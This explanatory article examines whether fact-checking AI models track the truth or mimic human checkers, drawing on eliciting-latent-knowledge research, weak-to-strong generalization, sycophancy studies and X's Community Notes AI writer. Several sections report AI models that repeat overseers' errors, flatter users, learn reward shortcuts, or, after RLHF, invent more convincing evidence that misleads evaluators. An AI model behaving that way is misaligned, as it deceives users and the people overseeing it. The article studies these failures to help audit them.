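# Do fact-checking models follow the truth or the verdicts of human checkers, and how to tell

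## Two things a fact-checking verdict can follow

A fact-checking model takes a checkable claim, such as "unemployment fell last year", looks for evidence, and returns a verdict of true, false, or not enough evidence. Developers usually train the model on verdicts that people have given and grade it by how often it gives the same ones. The model can therefore earn a good grade either by working out what is true or by predicting what the people will say. When the people are right, both methods lead to the same grade.

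### From claim to verdict

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) divides fact-checking into three steps: picking out claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, and predicting from that evidence whether the claim is true. Some systems add a fourth step, a written explanation of the prediction. The steps vary across research groups. The pipeline behind CheckThat!, a series of shared tasks for research teams, includes a search for earlier fact-checks of the same claim, according to *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026). In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model first splits a complicated claim into sub-claims. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which a retriever fetches the documents most relevant to the claim and a verifier reads them and picks one of three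 labels: supports, refutes, or not enough information.

A human fact-checker does much the same by hand. In July 2014 John Kerry, then US Secretary of State, said on television that a deal with Syria had got "100 percent of the chemical weapons out". Greenberg (2014), in *Kerry*, checked this claim for PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The international body overseeing the removal had announced a month earlier that the last of the chemicals identified for removal were aboard a ship. But an experienced weapons inspector mentioned discrepancies in what Syria had declared, and two declared sites that still awaited inspection. Greenberg rated the claim "Mostly True", and PolitiFact withdrew the rating three years later.

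### The models and the people they learn from

The oldest kind of model still in wide use is the trained classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into fixed categories. The organisers of *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a shared task on climate claims, built one by further training the language model DeBERTa on 488,018 examples from five datasets. Its verdict matched the existing label on 92.1% of a separate set of 77,843 examples. The organisers used it to score entries automatically, so the entries were judged indirectly against labels from people. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, uses a classifier for the simpler job of sorting claims by type and cutting the material that staff might look at from hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands.

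Chatbots with web search now do much of the fact-checking that the public sees. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) describe social media companies moving away from human fact-checkers and embedding chatbots on their platforms. On X alone, users made about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, according to *@Grok Is This True?*. For their own experiments, He, Horne and Nevo gave GPT 5.1 a search tool and instructed it to open with a verdict (true, false or unverifiable), cite at least three sources and stay under 300 words. Across 705 participants, its answers shifted trust in news headlines, including when the answers were wrong or inconclusive.

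A newer kind of model writes notes that add context to social media posts. The AI writers in X's Community Notes programme are an example. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains that volunteers rate these AI-written notes before they appear widely.

Those volunteers are one kind of human checker, meaning anyone whose judgement serves as the standard. Another kind is professional fact-checkers, such as those at PolitiFact, whose work supplied the claims in Liar, a popular early dataset. Many professional organisations sign up to the International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, which requires them to base their conclusions on evidence and to give enough detail for readers to replicate the work. The third kind is paid annotators, who label claims for a dataset, sometimes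 in bulk and sometimes as specialists in a field. A professional may spend a day on a claim and an annotator a few minutes, yet each verdict usually becomes one label with the same weight in a training set.

### Fact, verdict and opinion

Three things are easy to confuse: the fact (whether Syria still had chemical weapons in July 2014), the checkers' verdict on the claim, and the opinion of the user, who may write to a chatbot, "Kerry was obviously lying, wasn't he?" Shifting an answer towards an opinion someone has expressed, by more than that opinion is worth as evidence, is sycophancy. This is a separate fault from copying the checkers, because a model could resist every user's hints and still reproduce whatever PolitiFact would have said.

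For the relation between fact and verdict, two terms are enough. Truth-tracking means giving verdicts that change when the facts or the evidence change, whatever the checkers say. Mimicry means giving the verdict one would expect from human checkers, whatever the facts are. Take each in its pure form, with plain true-or-false claims and a truth-tracking model that has all the evidence it needs:

| | Checkers say "true" | Checkers say "false" |
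|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Truth-tracking: true. Mimicry: true. | Truth-tracking: true. Mimicry: false. |
| **The claim is false** | Truth-tracking: false. Mimicry: true. | Truth-tracking: false. Mimicry: false. |

The two policies give different verdicts only in the top right and bottom left cells, where the checkers are wrong. Testing more claims from the other two cells cannot distinguish a model that follows the truth from one that follows the checkers.

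Kerry's claim belongs in the bottom left if "Mostly True" counts as "true". Greenberg (2017), in *Revisiting the Obama track record on Syria's chemical weapons*, withdrew the original verdict after reports of a chemical attack on the town of Khan Sheikhoun, and wrote that "subsequent events have proved Kerry wrong". International investigators had by then concluded that Syrian forces dropped chemical bombs four times in 2014 and 2015. A model that perfectly mimicked PolitiFact's 2014 verdicts would still answer "Mostly True", even when given this evidence.

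But a model that follows the truth would probably also have rated the claim "Mostly True" if it had only the evidence available in July 2014. Greenberg points out that PolitiFact rates statements on what is known at the time, and the conclusive evidence came later. So a shared mistake does not prove that the model copies the checkers, since both may have relied on the same misleading documents. A better test is whether the model's verdict changes when the evidence changes.

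### What the score measures

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to check the long research reports that AI systems write, gives the usual score as a formula. The score is the share of claims on which ŷ = yʰ, where ŷ is the model's verdict and yʰ is the human label, so it measures agreement with human checkers. Accuracy is the share on which ŷ = y*, where y* is the true label, which nobody observes directly. The agreement rate can be used as a measure of accuracy only to the extent that yʰ matches y*.

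A little algebra shows how far apart the two can drift. Suppose the checkers are wrong on a share *e* of true-or-false claims. Let *k* be the share of claims the model gets right among those the checkers got right, and *m* the share of the checkers' errors that the model repeats. Then:

- agreement rate = (1 − *e*)*k* + *em*
- accuracy = (1 − *e*)*k* + *e*(1 − *m*)

A model's agreement rate minus its accuracy is *e*(2*m* − 1), where *e* is the share of claims the checkers get wrong and *m* is the share of those errors the model repeats. With checkers wrong on 10% of claims, and models right on 95% of the claims the checkers get right, a model that repeats 80% of the checkers' errors has an agreement rate of 93.5% and an accuracy of 87.5%. One that repeats only 20% of them has an agreement rate of 87.5% and an accuracy of 93.5%. Anyone who ranks these two models by agreement will pick the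 less accurate one. The gap can never exceed *e*, so if the checkers are wrong on 1% of claims, agreement and accuracy differ by at most one percentage point. How much the distinction matters therefore depends heavily on how good the human verdicts are.

### Why training might favour the mimic

The distinction has a precedent in AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. The people overseeing the AI can see only the camera footage, which a thief might fake. They train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases simple enough that they are sure of the right answers. Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" answers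 from the AI's own information about the vault. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

If every training answer is right, a model that reports the truth and one that predicts people's answers score equally well. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training then gives the AI no reason to choose the truth over what the questioner thinks is true, so it might as well flip a coin. Christiano and colleagues observe that if the people ever make a mistake, training favours the model that predicts their answers, because it reproduces the mistake.

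Fact-checking is in some ways the worse case of the two, because its training labels do contain mistakes. But these mistakes encourage a model to mimic the checkers only to the extent that they are predictable. A model can learn little from an annotator's random slip, beyond memorising that one example. If checkers repeatedly make the same mistake on a recognisable kind of claim, though, a model can learn the pattern and match their verdicts more often on new claims of that kind.

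### Three senses of "optimise"

When people ask whether a fact-checking model "optimises for" truth or approval, they may be asking about what its training rewards, what it has learned to do, or what it does in use. Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others.

The documentation often makes clear what the training rewards. If people supplied the labels and the model scores a point for each match, the training rewards agreement with them.

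It is harder to establish what the model learned. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with multiple-choice questions in which option A was always correct during training. Every label was right, but the model still learned to choose answers by position. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A proxy goal earns the same reward as the intended one during training, but the two diverge in new situations, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the field lacks a predictive understanding of how such behaviour arises, so nobody can yet say reliably in advance which goal a model will learn.

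Error-free labels do not guarantee that a model will follow the truth. A model rewarded for agreeing with human checkers may still learn to weigh the evidence, since that may be the easiest way to agree with checkers who are mostly right. The final score does not show whether a model follows the truth or the checkers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reward, describes how two agents can match the reference answers equally often even when one searches for evidence and the other guesses from memory. Only the agent that searches can handle facts it has not memorised.

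A model's behaviour in use depends on its set-up as well as its training. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* describes a language model that wrote fact-checking articles. It was given the professional checker's verdict at the start, as the task allowed, so that it would write towards a known conclusion. Its articles therefore follow the checkers by design, whatever the model had learned about weighing evidence. Similarly, He and colleagues turned one underlying model into a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker by changing its instructions and the news sites it could search.

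Models that follow only one of these policies are probably rare. Christiano and colleagues expect real models to reason in messy ways, taking shortcuts and using different methods in different situations. A model might look up the figures for a claim about unemployment, but predict a typical fact-checker's verdict on a claim about a politician's motives. The sensible question is therefore how much a model follows each policy, and on which claims.

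### Is truth anything more than human agreement?

A sceptic could object that the table's rows assume someone knows whether the claim is true, and that this person's judgement is also a human opinion. PolitiFact's correction was a human judgement, and so was the investigators' report it was based on. On this view, "the checkers are wrong" only ever means "other people disagree with them", and a model that predicts human verdicts well enough already does everything a fact-checker could be expected to do.

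The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) traces the most extreme form of this view to Richard Rorty, who once described truth as whatever a speaker's peers will let pass, other things being equal. If the peers are professional fact-checkers, copying their verdicts is the same as following the truth. But Rorty also allowed a cautionary use of "true", as when someone says that a claim is justified but might not be true, and this use is enough to make sense of the two disputed cells.

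Other philosophers who tie truth to human inquiry separate it more sharply from any particular verdict. For C. S. Peirce, the true opinion is the one that investigation would reach if it went on indefinitely, and a verdict written on the day of the broadcast is far from that. Hilary Putnam held that truth is independent of justification "here and now", though not of all justification. Ludwig Wittgenstein put the sceptic's question to himself in a passage of the *Philosophical Investigations* reproduced in *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. He answered that people agree in the language they use, not in their opinions. He compared this to measuring, where describing a method is different from obtaining a result. Two people who share a ruler, for example, still have to measure a table to learn its length.

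An auditor doesn't have to settle the philosophical question, because some checks are made later than the first verdict, more thoroughly, or independently of the people who gave it. Kerry's case is an example of a later check. Huang and colleagues ran a more thorough one. They recruited specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in their own fields, and mixed in claims whose answers the researchers already knew, most of them real sentences into which they had inserted an error. Working alone, the specialists were right on 60.8% of these hidden claims. After four rounds of weighing the evidence that AI agents offered against existing verdicts, they were right on 90.9%. The hidden claims were deliberately hard and four in five were unsupported, so the 60.8% figure is a poor guide to how accurate checkers are on ordinary news. But the inserted errors were there whether or not any specialist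 noticed them, so the improvement is hard to describe as a mere change of opinion.

More ordinary datasets have the same problem. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined cases in which models disagreed with the human labels in fact-verification benchmarks, found labelling errors among them, and produced a corrected collection. Professional fact-checkers also treat their verdicts as fallible, since the IFCN code requires them to say how they handle mistakes that call for a revised conclusion.

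Independence is the hardest of these to secure. Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, defended the profession partly by showing a high level of consistency in fact-checking. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replied that shared political bias could explain the agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. Uscinski's logic is right, because a second check that relies on the same sources and assumptions as the first adds little. His objection also depends on a distinction between truth and agreement, which the sceptic denies. If truth were only agreement, nobody could accuse checkers of agreeing on something false.

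The sceptic is partly right. Uscinski distinguishes verifiable facts from claims about the future and from contestable claims about the causes of political or economic events. Full Fact's classifier similarly filters out predictions because they cannot be verified. If no later, more thorough or independent check is available for a claim, nobody can tell which row of the table it belongs in. We can then compute only an agreement rate, and we can't tell how close it is to accuracy.

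## Find out what the training rewarded

Developers train fact-checking models in three main ways. They can train the model to reproduce labels checkers have already given, reward it whenever its verdict matches a label, or reward it for answers people like. Many models are trained in more than one of these ways. An auditor starts by finding out which were used and whose judgement supplied the labels or rewards, because each kind of training can make verdicts depart from the truth in a different way.

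### Learning to reproduce labels

In supervised learning, the model reads a claim and its evidence and assigns a probability to each possible verdict. A loss function then penalises it whenever it gave the checker's label a low probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Take a group of claims that look alike to the model, and suppose checkers labelled a share *q* of them "true". If the model gives "true" the probability *p* on each of them, its average penalty is

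*L*(*p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

The derivative is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero exactly when *p* = *q*. A model therefore gets the lowest penalty by matching the checkers' split. If they called 70% of such claims true, the model should give "true" a probability of 0.7, and if it has to pick one verdict, it should pick the one checkers gave most often. The formula has no term for whether the claims are true, so their truth can affect the result only by affecting *q*.

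The harm this does depends on where the wrong labels are. Suppose checkers label 1,000 claims true or false and get 100 wrong, and that the model has enough evidence to work out whether each claim is true.

If the 100 errors are random slips, about one label in ten is wrong on every kind of claim, so the most common label for each kind is still the right one. A model that always gives the true verdict matches 900 labels. A model could beat it by memorising the slips, but no rule that carries over to new claims can, because nothing about a claim shows whether the checker slipped.

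Now suppose all 100 errors fall on one recognisable kind of claim. Say that 120 of the claims quote a real statistic for the wrong year, which makes them false, and that hurried checkers passed 100 of these as true. A model can now match more labels by calling every claim of this kind true:

| | Labels matched | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Model that follows the evidence on every claim** | 900 | 1,000 |
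| **Model that calls all 120 wrong-year claims true** | 980 | 880 |

The training favours the second model because it matches 80 more labels than the first. The second model is also less accurate on these claims than the checkers it learned from, since it gets all 120 wrong and they got 100 wrong.

The true verdict is the best one to give as long as fewer than half of the labels for that kind of claim are wrong. If the same 100 errors fell on a kind with 250 claims, 40% of the labels there would be wrong, and the true verdict would still match the label with a probability of 0.6. A kind of claim can be quite narrow, defined by anything the model can detect, including the topic, the speaker or a turn of phrase. A developer who reports only that 10% of the labels are wrong has left out how the errors are spread across kinds of claim, which matters most.

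### Paying for a match

In reinforcement learning, the model produces a whole attempt, with searches and reasoning, and a program scores the result. *Veri-R1* (2025) trains models to verify claims in this way. The main part of its reward is 2 points if the model's verdict equals the dataset's label and 0 otherwise. The full formula is

*R* = *R*<sub>label</sub> × *w*<sub>validity</sub> + *R*<sub>evidence</sub> + *R*<sub>format</sub>

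The last two terms reward finding evidence and following the required format. The weight *w*<sub>validity</sub> discourages lucky guesses, such as answering "support" after verifying only one part of a claim. The model gets the full label reward for "support" or "refute" only if it has found all the evidence listed in the dataset.

This is a sensible design, and it reduces the reward for guessing from a claim's wording. But it cannot correct a wrong label. A model that reads the evidence correctly and contradicts a wrong label loses the 2 points, just as it would if it had misread the evidence and contradicted a correct one.

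Rewarding a model for matching checkers' verdicts also changes how it should handle disagreement among them. On claims that checkers call true 70% of the time, always answering "true" scores 1.4 points on average, while answering "true" only 70% of the time scores 2 × (0.7² + 0.3²), or 1.16. The reward therefore favours giving the majority verdict every time, whereas supervised learning would have preserved the split as a probability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that GRPO, a common training method of this type, makes a model more likely to succeed than it was at the start. Success here means matching the label, although in arithmetic it usually means being correct.

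### Two reporters that fit the same labels

The problems so far have come from wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues' argument about the diamond in the vault is more worrying because it applies even when every label is right. They picture the AI's knowledge and the human's knowledge as two networks of linked facts. The AI's network might record what is at every point in space, while the human's might record only whether the diamond is in the room. The direct translator checks the AI's network for the diamond and puts the answer in human terms. The human simulator feeds only the video into the human's network. As long as the video shows enough for a person to answer correctly, the two reporters give the same answer.

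A fact-checking model could be in the same position. Suppose annotators judged each claim from two documents, while the model has read thousands. A translator would use everything it has read, and a simulator would predict the verdict an annotator would reach from the two documents. When those documents lead to the correct verdict, the label can't distinguish a translator from a simulator.

Better labels can still reward the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues consider having someone tamper with the vault and then label the footage, since this person knows things that an observer would miss. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would fit those labels too. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, soon offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One proposal was to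 reward reporters whose answers differ between a world where the diamond is safe and a world where a hacked camera shows the same picture. A bad reporter could pass this test by choosing at random among the worlds that fit the picture. The organisers describe a counterexample to each main family of proposals, including the prizewinners.

These arguments concern the worst case. They show that a bad reporter could survive training, and leave open how often one would.

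*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into theorems. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with separate symbols for facts about the world, an agent's decisions, and the quantity the agent is trained to maximise. An arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when making it. In one example, an AI judges whether pieces of code are correct and earns a reward when its answer matches an evaluator's best guess. One version of the diagram has an arrow from the code's correctness to the evaluator, who can therefore see whether the code is correct. The other version has no such arrow, because the code contains flaws too subtle for the evaluator to find. The example works equally well for claims.

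An agent is honest, in their definition, if it reports whatever it considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" reports the evaluator's best guess. They prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between agents that do equally well.

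The first result generalises the wrong-year example, in which the model that repeats the checkers' error scores highest. It is less alarming than it sounds, because "robustly capable" means behaving optimally under every possible change to the environment, and no real model does that. The second result is stated only as a possibility ("may"), with no probability attached. It also covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that read a model's internal activity.

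The human simulator may simply have learned to reason about the inputs roughly as a person does, without using the better information available to it. This need not involve flattery. When the labels are flawless, "work out the answer" is arguably a simpler rule to learn than "work out what a person would answer", since the second requires the same reasoning plus an extra step. On this reading, the model fails to generalise from claims that people can settle to claims they cannot. An auditor who only checks whether a model gives in to users would miss this failure. The argument from simplicity weakens once the labels contain predictable mistakes, as in the wrong-year example.

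### Students that outgrow their teachers

According to the theory, a perfect learner copies its supervisor's systematic errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested what imperfect learners do. They trained a small "weak" model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do.

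The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, and the strong model trained on the weak model's labels 70%, then training on the weak labels has recovered half of the gap. A strong model that copied the weak model perfectly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

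The stronger models outperformed the weaker models that taught them, by an amount that varied greatly with the task. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between itself and the GPT-2-level model it learned from. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. When predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the stronger models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

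The students also copied some of their teachers' errors. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, which cannot happen unless they repeat mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its performance on correct labels often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the teacher's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, reduced the copying. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this term raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

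Later work has looked for the reasons. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations that earlier researchers relied on: the student has more capacity, its training constrains it more heavily, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. The last two depend on training details that the developer of a fact-checking model could easily change without thinking about errors.

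These results are good news for fact-checking, but Burns and colleagues raise a large reservation. Their strong models had probably not learned much about how a small language model goes wrong. Future models will probably have learned in detail how people behave, which would make human errors easier to imitate. A fact-checking model has often been trained on a great deal of human writing, and may have learned the checkers' habits from it. Burns and colleagues also found that students surpassed their teachers by more when the teachers' errors were hard to imitate, and an error that checkers repeat on one recognisable kind of claim is very easy to imitate.

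### Training on what people prefer

Chatbots that check facts have usually also been trained on human preferences, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers and choose the better one, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A person's judgement about truth affects this training only as one of the reasons they might prefer an answer.

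Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether such preferences encourage sycophancy. At Anthropic, they had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer people had chosen, and was right 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Each feature had only a small effect on the probability that an answer was chosen, about 6 percentage points at most, and people also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

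A second experiment, closer to fact-checking, took 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed each one persuasively with answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers, who could not look anything up, also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their errors came from being unable to tell which answer was right rather than from wanting their own opinions confirmed.

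Sharma and colleagues found mixed evidence that preference training causes sycophancy, though many people concluded from this work that it does. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present before that stage began. Choosing the answer the reward model scored highest, out of up to 32, reduced two of the three forms they measured.

Two studies from late 2026 further weaken the idea that people simply prefer answers that agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) note that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They graded answers in three preference datasets by how much they agreed with the user, and recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs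 and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which gathers choices from annotators in five countries. It was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Who chooses the answers, and under what instructions, seems to matter more than any general human preference for agreement.

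Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers published the intermediate versions. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Their test on factual questions is the most relevant here. It counts how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects, using questions in mathematics and medicine:

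| Correct answers abandoned (%) | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SmolLM3 3B** | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| **OLMo 3 7B** | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| **Tülu 3 8B** | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

The rates are high from the start, and preference training lowers them in two of the three models. On a separate test, the largest increase in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. So even rewarding a model for correct answers does not guarantee that it won't be sycophantic on other tasks.

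Yang and colleagues' evidence does not fully rule out preference training as a source of sycophancy. The models are small, and stronger models wrote much of the text used for their supervised fine-tuning. Those stronger models had been through preference training and may have passed on its effects. In all three models, the preferred answers in the preference data also scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the rejected ones. These results suggest that preference data can reward sycophancy, and that an auditor has to examine the earlier training stages as well.

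Replacing the human rater with an AI judge does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than a model trained with instructions that played down the same values. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

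### Approval without correctness

Rewarding approval has another effect, which is more serious for models that explain their verdicts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right. In a second task, ten programming students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

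The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one built on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. Approval rose by 6.0 points with the first and 9.4 with the second, and by 14.3 points in the programming task, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators got worse at catching errors:

| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
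|---|---|---|
| **Questions, task-specific reward** | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Questions, general reward** | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Programming** | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained model still invented evidence, but more convincingly. Its arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent, so readers lost an easy way to spot them. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of the questions, which is worse than chance.

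Reinforcement learning itself is probably not to blame. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers, it became more correct, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The experiment used small models and hurried evaluators, so its percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots judged by professionals. But the problem could still arise in fact-checking, because hurried raters are common and a fact-check usually comes with an argument for its verdict. The same risk applies to X's AI note writers, whose notes need good ratings from volunteers to be widely shown.

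### What to ask the developer

A developer who knows how the model was trained should be able to answer these questions without running any new tests:

- Who gave the labels, how long did they spend on each claim, and what evidence did they see? If the model sees more than they did, its verdict may be better informed than the label it has to match.
- Did several people label each claim, and did the training keep their disagreements or only the majority verdict?
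- How often are the labels wrong for each topic, type of speaker and type of claim? An overall error rate cannot reveal a kind of claim on which most labels are wrong.
- When a fact-checker withdraws or changes a verdict, does the label change too? PolitiFact withdrew its rating of Kerry's claim after three years, and a dataset copied before then would still contain it.
- What exactly earns a reward, and how many points does each part carry? A correct verdict that contradicts the label should be worked through as an example.
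- Does anyone reward the written explanation, and do they have time to open its sources?
- If an AI judge gives the reward, what do its instructions say about tone, empathy or respect for the user's view?
- What training had the model already received, and which other models wrote the examples for it?
- How did the developer decide when to stop training? In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping when performance on correct labels peaked recovered 10 points more of the gap than stopping by the weak labels. A small set of carefully verified claims, kept out of training, would let a developer choose the stopping point by accuracy.

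## A system built to win ratings: AI writers of Community Notes

Most of these questions have public answers for Community Notes, X's large fact-checking system. X releases the code, notes and ratings, and its staff have described in detail the AI that writes about half of the notes readers see. They built it to write notes that raters will find helpful, which makes it the clearest case in everyday use of a fact-checker optimised for human approval.

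A community note is a short, sourced comment under a post on X. Volunteers propose notes and rate each other's as "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. AI writers have been able to propose notes since September 2025, but only people can rate notes.

### How the score works

The scoring algorithm tries to predict every rating, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for the rating that rater *u* is expected to give note *n*:

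*r̂*<sub>un</sub> = μ + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> · *f*<sub>n</sub>

- μ is the global mean, or how generously people rate in general.
- *i*<sub>u</sub> is the rater intercept, or how lenient this particular rater is.
- *f*<sub>u</sub> · *f*<sub>n</sub> is the rater factor times the note factor. It raises the prediction when rater and note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean opposite ways.
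- *i*<sub>n</sub> is the note intercept, the approval that the other terms cannot explain.

The note intercept serves as the helpfulness score. A note's status is "helpful" at 0.40 or above, "not helpful" at −0.08 or below, and "needs more ratings" in between. The algorithm has no data on anyone's politics and infers the factors from who tends to agree with whom, but Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, observe that these factors line up closely with left and right.

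A simplified example shows why a high intercept means approval from both sides. Suppose the global mean and rater intercept add up to 0.4 for everyone, and raters fall into two camps with factors of +1 and −1:

| | Average rating, camp +1 | Average rating, camp −1 | Note factor | Note intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Note A** | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |
| **Note B** | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.10 | No |

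If 90% of the raters belonged to the first camp, note B would have the higher average rating, 0.90 against 0.85, and would win a simple vote. The algorithm attributes most of note B's support to shared viewpoint and keeps the note hidden.

The real algorithm also penalises large values, intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it attributes approval to viewpoint where possible. Li and Bakker point out that this penalty lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings to reach helpful status. Whether a note is true affects its score only through the people judging it, as when a model learns from labels.

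### Inside the Community Writer

The largest AI writer is the Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues built and evaluated. All six of them work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI. Their system has to follow the same rules as outside developers' bots, and its code is public. It takes posts from feeds that X assembles out of users' requests for notes, then passes them through a series of models:

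| Part | What it works from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **Notable Post Model** | The post's content, author and engagement | Predicts whether the post will get a helpful note |
| **Two writers, CN Grok and Grok 4.20** | The web, and text, images and video on X | Research the post, then draft a note or decline |
| **ClaimOpinion model** | The wording of post and note | Predicts which draft raters will find most helpful |
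| **Helpfulness Rejector** | Post, note and its own searches | Predicts whether the note will reach helpful status |
| **Recent Context Rejector** | 100 recent helpful notes and 100 recent failures | Blocks notes that repeat a pattern in the failures |
| **Screenshot Rejector** | Screenshots of the post and the cited pages | Blocks notes whose sources do not match the post's images or video |
| **Deletion Model** | The first ratings, grouped by raters' viewpoint | Deletes notes that are unlikely to reach helpful status |

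The writers do look at evidence, and the Screenshot Rejector checks it most strictly. If a note says a video is old, the cited page must contain exactly the same footage. This check covers only posts with media, though, and it doesn't test whether the cited page is right.

Most of the other parts predict what raters will do. The Notable Post Model, the ClaimOpinion model, the Recent Context Rejector and the Deletion Model do this without opening a source. The Helpfulness Rejector can search the web, but its developers trained it to predict whether a note will reach helpful status. If it finds that a note is accurate but that raters will reject it, its training favours blocking the note.

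CN Grok is a version of the Grok language model with extra training on Community Notes data, including what people previously found helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed the idea in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* and called it "reinforcement learning from community feedback". Three of them, including Miller, worked on Community Notes at X, and the rest were at universities. They suggested training a reward model to predict how different types of user would rate a draft, calculating the note intercept from those predicted ratings, and using it as the reward. Chatbots go through the same kind of preference training, but it rewards what one person would choose instead of cross-partisan approval.

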